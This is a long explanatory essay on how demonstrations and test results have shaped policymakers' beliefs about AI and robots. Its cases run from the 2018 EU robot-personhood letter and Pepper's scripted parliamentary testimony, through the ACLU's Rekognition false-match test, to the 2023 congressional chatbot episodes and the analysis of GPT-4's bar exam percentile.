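In April 2018, 156 experts from 14 European countries objected to the proposal in an open letter to the Commission. Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, led the effort, and by 8 June the letter had 257 signatories. The experts wrote that the proposal rested on "an overvaluation of the actual capabilities of even the most advanced robots", according to The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*. They also blamed science fiction and "a few recent sensational press announcements" for distorting how people saw robots.

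The signatories also had legal objections that would apply however clever robots became. Nevejans told Delcker that legal personhood would "erase the responsibility of manufacturers". In the letter, the signatories argued that robots with a legal personality modelled on that of humans might acquire rights that would conflict with the European Convention on Human Rights.

Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg member of the European Parliament who wrote the report behind the resolution, replied on 13 April. Hansens writes in *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights* that she said the experts had read only part of the report. It asked the Commission to study the implications of a legal status and did not call for creating one. She preferred to hold liable whoever was best placed to prevent the risk.

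Delvaux also rejected the idea that electronic personality meant treating robots like people. In a 2018 interview with Leaders League, *Mady Delvaux-Stehres (European Parliament)*, she compared it to the legal personality of a company. She said it might be used to raise a fund for victims if a robot injured someone and no person could be held liable. She acknowledged the criticism that companies might take bigger risks if they no longer answered for their products.

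The company analogy is a good reply to part of the letter, because a company can own property and be sued without having a mind, and so could an electronic person. But the proposal also assumed that robots would cause harm that nobody could trace to a person, and the critics had reason to doubt that this would happen soon. At a May 2018 seminar in Utrecht, described on the RENFORCE Blog, Roeland de Bruijn and Madeleine de Cock Buning argued that people could still trace the human involvement in what robots did.

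Parliament's wording also invited criticism. The resolution opens with references to Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion and the Golem of Prague, and later describes robots as "more and more similar to agents" that can take "quasi-independent decisions". Delcker noted that the best systems of the time excelled at single tasks such as recognising images or playing Go. The experts were probably right that this language overstated what the machines could do, but they treated one of several options listed for study as though it were a plan.

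No new law followed quickly. In her interview that April, Delvaux complained that the Commission would not propose legislation before the end of the parliamentary term. She told Delcker that Parliament might eventually decide that electronic personality was "not a good idea", and that her main aim had been to start a public debate.

### Pepper before the Education Committee

On 16 October 2018, Pepper, a humanoid robot from the Japanese company SoftBank, appeared as a witness before a committee of the British Parliament. Middlesex University brought it to a hearing on automation and skills. AI News (2018) reported that Robert Halfon, the committee's chair, had justified the invitation with a joke about "the march of the robots".

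The House of Commons Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018) is the official transcript of Pepper's appearance. Halfon and another member, James Frith, asked Pepper five questions, and it answered in polished paragraphs. When Frith asked what role humans would have, Pepper replied that "we will always need the soft skills that are unique to humans". When Halfon asked about its role at the university, Pepper began by describing a research project on care for the elderly, which used "another robot similar to me, but with a different software".

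The whole exchange was scripted, and the robot took its prompts from a student's smartphone, according to Telecare Aware's *A critical take on Pepper's Parliament Question Time (UK)*, which drew on a Wired article. Times Higher Education's *Middlesex robot 'gives evidence' to MPs* (2018) reported that a committee spokesperson had said beforehand that it would "be clear on the day that Pepper's responses are not spontaneous". Halfon introduced the session as a chance to "showcase" the work of the university and its robot but didn't mention the script.

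Telecare Aware's editor admitted to missing the warning in the press coverage and being too credulous. An Agence France-Presse story in the South China Morning Post described Pepper as "a walking, talking robot", although it moves on wheels.

The MPs seem to have been less impressed. Lucy Powell joked that Pepper was better than some of the ministers who had appeared before the committee, then asked the students about their work. Thelma Walker, a former teacher, asked what skills teachers would need to keep Pepper from becoming a toy. The committee learned more about what Pepper could do from Martin Loomes, the university's dean of science and technology, than from the robot's five answers. He admitted that a classroom with steps or carpet would make the robot fall over, and that the network "almost certainly won't work".

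Nothing in these exchanges suggests that any MP overestimated Pepper. Unlike readers of a short news report, the MPs could question the people who programmed it, which fits Collins's remark that distance lends enchantment.

### Tesla's Optimus robots

On 10 October 2024, Tesla hosted investors, analysts and fans at its "We, Robot" event at a film studio in Burbank, California. Its Optimus robots poured drinks, gave high fives and played rock, paper, scissors with the guests. It was the first time people outside the company could interact with the robots directly.

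Tesla employees oversaw many of these interactions remotely, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla Optimus bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources familiar with the matter. The robots did walk without remote control, using AI. One source said that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had asked for the robots only about three weeks before the event, too late to get the software ready.

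Guests therefore met a robot that walked by itself but often needed a human operator to interact with them. Someone who judged it as they would a person would have assumed it could do both by itself. Musk encouraged this assumption. He told the crowd that Optimus "can be a teacher, babysit your kids", and that it would do whatever they could think of, but he did not mention the operators in his webcast remarks. A video that appeared to come from the event showed one robot acknowledging that a human was assisting it. Fortune (2025) quotes the robot as adding, "I'm not yet fully autonomous".

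Professional investors were impressed. Dan Ives of Wedbush wrote that the robot was potentially much closer to reality than people had thought beforehand. Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management later acknowledged the possibility of remote control and said he had been "fooled", though he still thought the event offered a "window into the potential" of such products. Tesla's shares fell sharply the next day, but the main complaint was that the event had been vague about driverless taxis.

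Munster had a point. A robot that can pour a drink under remote control has hands good enough for the job, and better software might one day replace the operator. But the guests could not tell from the show how far away that software was.

A year later, in October 2025, Musk replied to a post showing Optimus practising martial arts by saying that the movements were "AI, not tele-operated". If he was right, no hidden operator was controlling the robot, but his reply doesn't establish how much the robot decided for itself.

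### Kung fu on television

The same uncertainty surrounds the robots of Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer. At the 2026 Spring Festival Gala, China's televised New Year show, dozens of its G1 robots performed synchronised kung fu. *Inside the Robot Mind* explains that the moves came from motion-capture recordings of human experts. The body controller, which the article calls the "least cognitive layer" of the robot's brain, produced most of what viewers saw. Unitree had been fairly open about the method.

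The G1's choreographed routine was a real engineering achievement. Keeping a robot upright through a kick is hard, and the G1 is smaller and cheaper than Unitree's earlier H1. For officials, the routine was useful evidence that China could build agile humanoids in some numbers. It was much weaker evidence that the robots could work in a warehouse or fight as soldiers, because those jobs require a robot to recognise unfamiliar objects and decide what to do about them, and a choreographed routine does not.

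### What robots achieved in tests

Google DeepMind's results for Gemini Robotics 2, a model it released in July 2026, show how uneven robot skills can be. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives the company's own figures for Apollo, a humanoid made by Apptronik. With one type of hand, Apollo succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. Most people would consider these the same skill. Changing a bulb requires both, so if the two steps were independent, the robot would succeed about a third of the time ($0.92 \times 0.36 \approx 0.33$).

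The robot's success rate also varied on other tasks. It tied a rubbish bag in 44% of attempts and completed a dustpan task in 32%. With a different type of hand, it picked things up from a table in 68.4% of attempts and from the floor in 45.7%.

The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* also describes a demonstration from the launch, in which an Apollo 2 robot heard an instruction to put a watering can in a green bin on the bottom shelf, walked to a table and picked up the can. A viewer could not have guessed the success rates from this, because a robot that succeeds 68.4% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in three takes.

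Google DeepMind built Gemini Robotics 2 specifically for robots. General-purpose language models can control robots too, although in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues listed reasoning about physical space among the things such systems struggled with. In tests by Anthropic, language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints directly, but completed real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a controller that engineers had already trained. Anthropic concluded that current models cannot control a humanoid without such a controller. The balance shown at the gala is therefore a useful component for a more general robot, but it is weak evidence that the robot has the other components.

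Experts have also expected too little of robots. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the designer of a set of difficult household tasks says he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had assumed that inserting a key or spreading peanut butter required sensing force. Robots at the company Physical Intelligence did both using only vision, after training on hundreds of examples per task in which people operated them remotely.

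## The 2018 test that matched members of Congress to arrest photographs

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaigning group, set out to show the failings of Rekognition, a face recognition service that Amazon sold to the public and to police. It ran photographs of every member of the US Congress through the software, which wrongly matched 28 members to arrest photographs. A later test reproduced the false matches. Their implications for police use depend on a setting that the ACLU left at its default and on which of several error rates one considers.

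### Scores and thresholds

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), a study by the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how face recognition software works. The software finds the face in a photograph and converts it into a list of numbers related to the person's identity. To compare two photographs, it calculates a similarity score from their lists and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. The simplest kind of search compares one photograph with every photograph in a database.

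The software can make a false match, when photographs of two different people score above the threshold, or a miss, when two photographs of the same person score below it. Raising the threshold produces fewer false matches and more misses, so the right setting depends on the job. An airline that uses face recognition to board passengers needs a high threshold, while a detective who would rather look through fifty candidates than overlook the right one may want no threshold.

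Rekognition's similarity scores are easy to misread because Amazon expresses them as percentages. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) warns that similarity scores are not probabilities. A score of 80% does not mean an 80% chance that the photographs show the same person, and the same score can mean different things in different products.

### The test

In *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*, ACLU lawyer Snow (2018) describes how the group built a database of 25,000 publicly available arrest photographs and searched it for each member of the House and Senate, using Amazon's default settings. The 28 members falsely matched included Republicans and Democrats, among them the civil rights leader John Lewis. The test cost $12.33. Snow called on Congress to impose a moratorium on police use of face recognition.

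The test was closer to an evaluation than most demonstrations are, because the ACLU searched for every member of Congress and reported how many searches went wrong. But it tested only for false matches, not for misses. Comparitech's *Amazon face recognition falsely matches 105 US and UK politicians* explains that measuring misses in its own repeat of the test would have required adding other photographs of the politicians to the database.

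### Two in a million or one in twenty

Searching for 535 members of Congress among 25,000 arrest photographs takes $535 \times 25{,}000 = 13{,}375{,}000$ comparisons. The software falsely matched 28 members, which is about two for every million comparisons but 5.2% of the members searched. The same errors make the software look almost perfect when counted per comparison and unfit for police work when counted per person.

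NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the formula that connects them. If each comparison has a chance $f$ of producing a false match, the chance that a search of $N$ photographs produces at least one is

$$F = 1-(1-f)^N.$$

When the chance $F$ that a search produces a false match is small, it is roughly the number of photographs $N$ times the chance $f$ of a false match on each one. The ACLU's result implies that $f$ was about 2.15 in a million. At the same threshold, a database of 250,000 photographs would produce a false match in about 42% of searches, and a database of a million in about 88%. These projections would be wrong for the search programs that adjust their scores to keep false matches from rising with the size of the database.

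The 5% figure is the relevant one for somebody whose photograph the police run through the system. Engineers can use the rate per comparison to estimate what will happen with a larger database. An officer looking at a match needs a third figure, the share of reported matches that are wrong. The ACLU's test couldn't measure this because it included no correct matches for the software to find.

London's Metropolitan Police and researchers at the University of Essex calculated very different error rates for the force's facial recognition system. According to Comparitech, the police divided false matches by the number of people scanned and reported one error in 1,000. The researchers divided false matches by the number of reported matches and got an error rate of 81%. In a later operation, the cameras scanned 8,600 faces and the system reported eight matches, seven of them false. The error rate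 for that operation was less than 0.1% by the police's method and 87.5% by the researchers' method.

### Amazon's objection and the reply

Matt Wood, an Amazon executive, argued the next day that the default confidence threshold of 80% suited many general uses but that police should use 99% (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*, 2018). An Amazon spokesperson gave Route Fifty a lower figure, at least 95%, and called 80% acceptable for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals" (*Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems*, 2018). Biometric Update's *Amazon dismisses ACLU criticism of its facial recognition technology* reported that Amazon also ran a similar test at 99%, with more than 30 times as many faces, and found no false matches for members of Congress.

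Comparitech's results support Amazon on this point. About two years after the ACLU's test, it searched for 530 members of Congress and 1,429 British politicians in four sets of 25,000 arrest photographs. With the threshold at 80%, the software falsely matched an average of 32 members of Congress, so the ACLU's result was not just bad luck. At 95% and above, there were no false matches for either group in about 196 million comparisons. However, the test used clear portraits, which street cameras rarely capture. The absence of false matches also doesn't show how often the software would miss a true match, since a threshold high enough to reject every photograph would produce the same result.

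Amazon itself shipped the product with the threshold at 80%, and it could have required police customers to use 99% if that was essential for police work. For its article *Defense of Amazon's Face Recognition Tool Undermined*, Gizmodo asked the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, the only police customer Amazon had acknowledged, whether it followed the 99% recommendation. The office answered, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." One of its slides showed a correct match with a score of 96.03%, which a 99% threshold would have discarded. Amazon told Gizmodo that police who ignored the recommendation were not using the product irresponsibly.

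The sheriff's answer undermined Amazon's defence, but it also made the ACLU's test a poorer guide to police work. The office said it treated search results as leads and did not allow investigators to act on a lead alone. Without a threshold, a search returns candidates even when the right person isn't in the database, so a reviewer has to judge whether any of them is a match. Grother and colleagues cite evidence that people vary in this skill and some are poor at it. The ACLU tested the software without a human reviewer, and nobody in the dispute measured how many of the 28 errors an officer would have caught.

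### Race and the false matches

People of colour made up about 20% of Congress but nearly 40% of the false matches (11 of 28, by IFSEC Global's count). The software therefore falsely matched about 10% of members of colour and 4% of the others. If race had made no difference, a gap this large would have occurred about 1.5% of the time. Gizmodo Australia mistook the share of false matches for an error rate and reported that the software got 39% of non-white members wrong, nearly four times the true figure.

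Snow told The New York Times that the results raised the concern that "facial recognition has a race problem" (*Amazon's Facial Recognition Wrongly Identifies 28 Lawmakers, A.C.L.U. Says*, 2018). This gap could arise in two ways. The software may be worse at telling people in some groups apart. Or the database may contain more people from those groups, which gives the software more chances to match their members falsely, because false matches are much more common within a group than between groups. The ACLU did not publish its photographs, so outsiders cannot tell how much each cause contributed. The cause makes little difference to someone the police wrongly suspect, but a legislator needs to know it to choose a remedy, because better software would not correct an unbalanced database.

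### What NIST found

In the far larger NIST study of December 2019, Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while miss rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. False matches were generally most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces.

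Searches of 1.6 million FBI arrest photographs produced more false matches for African American women. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*, NIST's announcement as reproduced by Price (2019), reports that this was not true of every algorithm and that the most equitable ones were also among the most accurate. Grother and colleagues could not detect a difference in false matches between groups for a few algorithms, including one from the company Idemia.

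The ACLU was therefore right to suspect that such differences were common, but its test of one product could not show how large they were in others. Grother and colleagues refused to average their results, comparing this to averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami. Others were less careful. The BBC News headline *Facial recognition fails on race, government study says* applied the claim to the whole technology, and the campaigners at Privacy SOS wrote that algorithms "across the board" were not ready. The Security Industry Association, the industry's trade group, emphasised the algorithms with "undetectable" differences in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*.

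People also generalised from one skill to another. Grother and colleagues complain that critics of face recognition often cited two studies showing poor accuracy on Black women, although those studies had tested software that guesses a person's gender. That software works differently, so its errors are weak evidence about whether another program can match two photographs.

NIST's study was the most thorough evidence available to lawmakers. It did not cover Rekognition, the product they were arguing about, because Amazon had not submitted it, The Washington Post reported. Amazon had argued that its service combined several models that could not be tested in isolation, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon finds zero false positives in Rekognition testing*.

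Face recognition algorithms still differ widely in how much their error rates vary between demographic groups. In results updated in December 2025, NIST set each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women who were not in the database produced a false match. With one algorithm, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times as high, or roughly 40%. With another, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. The database contained about 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which explains only a small part of the 200-fold gap.

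The best systems are now very accurate on good photographs. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) describes an NEC algorithm that missed 0.15% of the people it should have found, at a threshold that gave false matches in 0.1% of searches for people not in the database. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had come first in most of NIST's latest search tests.

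### Bans and a moratorium

Opposition to Rekognition was well under way before the test. The Congressional Black Caucus had written to Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, and Snow counted nearly 70 civil rights groups and more than 150,000 people who had asked the company to stop supplying governments. Lawmakers pressed Amazon for information in July and November 2018 and complained that its answers were insufficient. The New York Times' report on the test went into the record of a House hearing the following March.

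Cities and states acted faster than Congress. Guliani (2019), testifying for the ACLU before a House committee that May, said that San Francisco had voted to ban face recognition by city departments and that Massachusetts and Washington State were considering moratoriums on police use. Thirteen localities required legislative approval and a public impact assessment before officials could deploy new surveillance technologies. By December, California had banned face recognition on police body cameras, according to *NIST Study Confirms Racial Bias in Many Facial Recognition Algorithms* (Bitzionis, 2019). Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, and extended it indefinitely in 2021.

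It is hard to say how much the test contributed to any of this. It gave opponents a memorable example, but they already had other arguments, and Amazon held out for almost two years afterward.

The test gave lawmakers accurate and useful information about one product. Amazon was selling police a tool that falsely matched one innocent person in twenty at its default setting and with a fairly small database. A law requiring approval and an impact assessment is a sensible response, because officials can ask which threshold the police will use, how large the database is and who checks the results. Snow's wider conclusion, that "face surveillance is not safe for government use", needed evidence about other products, other settings and human review. A lawmaker who concluded from the 28 matches that face recognition doesn't work would have been wrong about the best systems.

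Lawmakers can also support a ban for reasons unrelated to errors. Snow argued that face surveillance would discourage people from protesting or practising their religion, and more accurate software would make that problem worse. Lawmakers who supported a ban only because of the false matches would have less reason to keep it as the software improved.

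## Chatbots before the US Congress and White House in 2023

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Anyone with a web browser could use it, so politicians could now give AI demonstrations themselves. Within a year, one US senator had opened a hearing with a synthetic copy of his voice, another had announced that ChatGPT had taught itself chemistry, and President Biden had looked at fake pictures of his dog. The press also widely repeated a bar exam result that OpenAI published for its new model, GPT-4.

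### A cloned voice in the Senate

On 16 May 2023 Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, opened a hearing on AI by playing a recording of a voice just like his, with a warning that technology was outpacing regulation and remarks on personal data, disinformation and inequality. He then said that neither the voice nor the words were his. Software trained on his Senate speeches had generated the voice, and ChatGPT had written the text after he asked it how he would open the hearing (Fortune, 2023). Northern Public Radio's *A leader in artificial intelligence is urging Congress to regulate it* (2023) called this possibly the first opening statement in Congress to use AI-generated audio.

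People in the room chuckled and looked at Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was waiting to testify, according to BNN Bloomberg. Blumenthal called the clip's realism amazing. He also said it demonstrated the "frightening" power of AI, according to Fox Business' *Senator kicks off AI hearing with deepfaked opening statement*.

The recording combined two skills, imitating a voice and writing a statement, and it was much better evidence of the first. The audience could compare the imitation with Blumenthal's real voice, since he read out the rest of his statement straight afterwards. The clip established that software could imitate him convincingly, although the audience didn't learn how many versions his staff had tried, and there are far more clean recordings of a senator than of most people. The text was less impressive, because opening statements follow a formula and a warning about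 technology outpacing regulation would suit almost any hearing on technology. It was evidence that ChatGPT could write like a senator, but not that it could work out how to regulate AI.

Blumenthal had already called the hearing, so the clip can't have caused it. The clip seems to have illustrated a position he already held. Akin Gump's *Senate Judiciary OpenAI Hearing* (2023) notes that he then proposed restrictions on AI systems, and even bans where companies invaded privacy for profit. Two other senators discussed a national regulator, an idea Altman supported. At a later hearing, Blumenthal reminded people of the cloned voice and said the future was "here and now", according to his office. He later put forward a legislative framework and hoped to have a bill by the end of the year.

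### ChatGPT and chemistry

Connecticut's other senator, Chris Murphy, had made a much bolder claim seven weeks earlier. On 26 March he wrote on Twitter that ChatGPT had "taught itself to do advanced chemistry". He said that nobody had programmed it to, and that it had decided to teach itself and then made its knowledge available to anyone who asked. He warned that something was coming and that "we aren't ready".

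The Daily Beast, relying on an unnamed source, traced the claim to a presentation by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns about the harms of technology. Harris later said in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post that they had interviewed a hundred leading people in AI and taken the talk, "The AI Dilemma", to New York, Washington and San Francisco. In a version from before GPT-4's launch, they said that such models had "silently taught themselves research-grade chemistry". Harris said that ChatGPT was better at research chemistry than many AI systems built for it, and that its makers had given over 100 million people the ability to make nerve gas from hardware-shop supplies.

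Harris did not name the research he had in mind. It may have been a February 2023 preprint, *Is GPT-3 all you need for low-data discovery in chemistry?*, which compared an earlier OpenAI model with dedicated machine-learning models on chemistry tasks. If so, he left out an important condition. The published version, Jablonka's *Leveraging large language models for predictive chemistry*, makes clear that the GPT-3 that matched or beat conventional methods had been fine-tuned, meaning that the researchers had trained it further on chemistry examples. It did best where data was scarce. The model had not taught itself, and it was not the ChatGPT that the public was using.

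AI researchers corrected Murphy within hours. Melanie Mitchell told him, "Every sentence is incorrect." In *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News*, she explains that nothing inside ChatGPT decides to do anything, and that its training text included plenty of chemistry. Murphy complained that it was easy to "terminology shame" policymakers, and said he had been using shorthand. Gizmodo Australia reported that he was "pretty sure" he was right about his premise that handing so many human functions to AI could be disastrous. He also accused his critics of trying to bully politicians out of regulating technology. Mitchell found this strange, since she and many of his other critics wanted AI companies to face more scrutiny.

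Mitchell was right about the training data and about ChatGPT not making decisions. But she went too far in rejecting "every sentence", because nobody at OpenAI had written rules of chemistry into ChatGPT, and it did answer anyone who asked. A senator also can't judge how good a model is at chemistry from an account of how it learns. The Daily Beast compared ChatGPT to the predictive text on a phone, which would have led readers to expect far too little of it.

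Tests were a better guide to language models' skill in chemistry. In *What can Large Language Models do in chemistry?*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested five models on eight tasks, with 100 questions per task and five runs of each. GPT-4 did best overall and beat a specialised program at describing molecules in words and designing them from a description. But no model got more than 8% right when translating between chemical names and other ways of writing a molecule, and GPT-4's accuracy at predicting the product of a reaction was 70% lower than a specialised program's.

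Harris was describing a version of ChatGPT that ran on an older model, GPT-3.5. Schrier cites tests in which GPT-3.5 solved only 10% of problems about salts and none about titration, a standard topic in introductory courses. Those failures could also have misled people, because Schrier found that GPT-4 made fewer of these errors and that simple prompting and a calculator eliminated them. In early 2023, a senator could have seen ChatGPT do well or badly at chemistry, depending on who chose the questions.

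### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. This test was closer to an evaluation than the senators' examples. It was the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. Half of its 400 points come from multiple-choice questions and half from written answers. GPT-4 scored about 298. Most states that use the exam require 270, and ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* lists Arizona's 273 as the highest pass mark.

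A percentile also depends on the comparison group, which OpenAI didn't identify. Martínez (2024) tried to identify it in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*. The exam's organisers do not publish percentiles, but the researchers who ran the simulated exam mentioned in a footnote that they had used a chart from a recent sitting. Martínez found that a chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois, which was similar to the Uniform Bar Exam, put a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

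February is a poor choice because most people who take the exam then have already failed it in July, and they tend to score lower. The median score on the Illinois charts was about 264 in February and 282 in July. GPT-4 is at about the 68th percentile on the July chart.

About 23% of July's candidates are also repeating the exam. Martínez wanted to compare GPT-4 with first-time takers only, but nobody publishes their full results, so he estimated them. He assumed that scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 287.6, based on official figures, and used New York's pass mark and first-time pass rate to calculate the spread. If the pass mark $x$ lies $z$ standard deviations from the mean $\mu$, the standard deviation is

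$$\sigma = \frac{x-\mu}{z}.$$

On this curve, GPT-4 beat about 62% of first-time takers. To compare it with qualified lawyers, Martínez removed everyone below 270, which was about 31% of the group. Of the remaining 69%, GPT-4 beat the 31% who scored between 270 and 298:

$$\frac{62-31}{100-31} \approx 45\%.$$

GPT-4 therefore scored slightly below the middle of those who passed. Martínez's abstract instead gives the 48th percentile, which his table lists for a score of 300.

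GPT-4 was much stronger on multiple-choice questions than on written answers, as Martínez's estimates show:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| February test-takers | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The written answers are closer to what lawyers do, but GPT-4's marks for them, which make up half its score, are less certain than the rest. Lawyers on the research team graded the answers by comparing them with good examples from Maryland. They did not report using an official marking guide, and at first they knew which answers were GPT-4's. Independent lawyers who graded samples without knowing which were GPT-4's gave marks at least as high.

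When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice half, GPT-4 got 75.6% right, almost the same as the original 75.7%. But its score depended on the prompt. It got 70.9% right with a bare request to answer the question and 79.5% with detailed instructions and worked examples. Among people who passed, those scores would rank at the 48th and 82nd percentiles.

According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion. His lower estimates depend on assumptions. For example, to get percentiles for each half of the exam among those who passed, he assumed that anyone who did badly on one half failed the whole exam, which he admits is implausible. But his objection to the February comparison does not depend on any of these assumptions.

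GPT-4 still passed, and GPT-3.5 would have been at about the 2nd percentile of first-time takers. A policymaker who heard only that OpenAI's models had gone from failing the bar exam to passing it would have been well informed. The "top 10%" claim suggested that GPT-4 was better than most lawyers, which was wrong even on the exam, and exam scores are a poor guide to how well someone does the job.

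Martínez documents how news outlets and legal scholars spread the 90th-percentile figure, but does not document whether it influenced any official. Turobov (2025) argues more generally in *AI's perfect scores won't fix imperfect politics* that high test scores may lead policymakers to think AI is ready for politically sensitive work.

### What Biden saw

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had seen AI-made images of himself and his dog and had learned about software that could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Biden had also seen "how it can make bad poetry", according to Fortune. This was the only weakness Reed listed, though he may have been joking.

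Reed said Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". At Camp David, Biden watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, and Reed said it gave him plenty more to worry about. But Fortune notes that the order had been in preparation for months and that Biden was already alarmed when he saw the film.

The Independent wrote that the images and audio prompted Biden's push on AI. Reed claimed less than that in his quoted remarks, and he was speaking for a White House that was promoting the order. Biden also had plenty of other advice. He met his science advisers twice to discuss AI, raised it at two cabinet meetings, and questioned industry leaders and advocates about what it could do.

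If the fakes did influence the order, they most likely influenced its provisions on labelling AI-generated content. That December, Arati Prabhakar, the White House's science and technology director, said every citizen should be able to tell whether an image or video really came from the government, Fortune reported. The order also set standards for testing the security of AI systems and protected personal data, but a fake picture of a dog gives little reason for either measure.

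Nothing in Reed's account suggests that Biden drew a false conclusion from what he saw. Software could make convincing fake images and copy voices. Reed doesn't say whether Biden took these as evidence about AI's other abilities.

### Wrong or only early?

AI has improved so much since 2023 that Murphy's warning may now look prescient. In February 2026, the Harvard Gazette (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had solved an open problem in theoretical physics, work of a kind GPT-4 could not do. GPT-5.2 Pro, another OpenAI model, proposed the answer, and the unreleased model proved it in 12 hours. Four physicists worked with the models and spent a week checking the solution and writing it up. One of them, who also worked for OpenAI, had expected the AI to fail.

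Murphy was right that something was coming, but he was wrong about what ChatGPT could do in March 2023, and later models don't change that. His forecast coming true also doesn't mean he had good grounds for it. Good evidence for the forecast would have looked different if the forecast had been false, but ChatGPT would have given the same answers about chemistry that month even if AI progress had been about to stop.

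Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes the point more precise. If $H$ is the forecast and $E$ is the evidence,

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)} \times \frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}.$$

Suppose a senator thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will do original research within three years. Suppose also that fluent answers about chemistry are 90% likely if AI will do so and 80% likely if it won't. Seeing such answers should raise the senator's estimate only to about 53%. Similarly, computers did eventually learn to translate, but the sixty sentences Dostert chose in 1954 were poor evidence for when they would.

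The same presentation included some better evidence of rapid progress. Raskin described a 2021 contest in which professional forecasters predicted that AI would take four years to reach 52% accuracy on competition mathematics. AI passed 50% in less than a year. GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 on the bar exam was similar evidence. Both examples compare results over time, so they would have looked different if progress had been slow.

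Harris and Raskin mixed this evidence with the chemistry claim and with predictions that are hard to check, such as that 2024 would be "the last human election". Hocky and White (2025) took more care. In *Looking back and to the future*, they graded the predictions about language models in chemistry that they had published four years earlier.

A lawmaker who thinks ChatGPT can already do research-grade chemistry has a reason to restrict it, while one who expects a later model to do so has a reason to fund regular tests, so that the government will know when it happens. Murphy has kept pressing for regulation, but by 2025 he was warning mainly about mass job losses and social upheaval, according to Perrigo (2025) in *TIME100 AI 2025*. Those warnings are closer to the premise he defended in 2023 than to his claim about chemistry.

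### Voice fraud

Vivid examples were most useful as warnings about voice fraud. Harris and Raskin described a caller who records a few seconds of a child's voice, then uses a clone of it to ask the parents for the child's social security number. They said that within a week of thinking of this, they learned that scammers were already doing it.

Blumenthal and Biden's staff were right to take voice cloning seriously. A demonstration shows this danger well because the audience hears almost exactly what a victim would hear. Nobody has to infer one skill from another, as Murphy did when he concluded from answers about chemistry that a machine could teach itself. Like other attackers, a fraudster can profit even if most attempts fail. People who have always trusted a familiar voice on the phone will probably learn more from hearing a good fake than from reading how often fakes succeed.

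The main objection is that vivid examples draw attention away from harms that are harder to show. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had advised the Biden White House on AI policy, told VentureBeat that deepfake "show-and-tell" events in Washington and San Francisco were part of an organised campaign of fear, though he didn't know who was behind it. He was more worried about automated decision systems already in use, and cited Black taxpayers facing audits at three times the rate of white taxpayers.

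He had a point about which harms make good demonstrations, but he offered no evidence of a campaign. He also thought it was good that ChatGPT had made more people concerned about AI, so it did not only draw attention away from other problems. Lawmakers who wanted to act on voice fraud still needed to know how often it happened, how much money victims lost, and whether banks or phone companies were better placed to stop it, none of which they could learn from a clip.

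## The GPT-5 launch of August 2025 and the belief that progress had stalled

The chatbots of 2023 convinced many politicians that AI was improving fast. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, the successor to the model that had passed the bar exam, and the launch was a disappointment. Within days newspapers were asking whether AI progress had stalled, and two White House advisers dismissed forecasts of much more powerful systems. The measurements available that month showed no sign of a general slowdown, though they were evidence against forecasts of the fastest progress.

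### A big name for a modest step

OpenAI had led people to expect that each new number in the GPT series meant a bigger model, trained with much more computing power. Altman, its chief executive, raised expectations further when he wrote in January that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI" (quoted in Goldman, 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*). OpenAI's charter defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as an autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Altman also said that GPT-5 scared him and was like having a PhD adviser on any topic.

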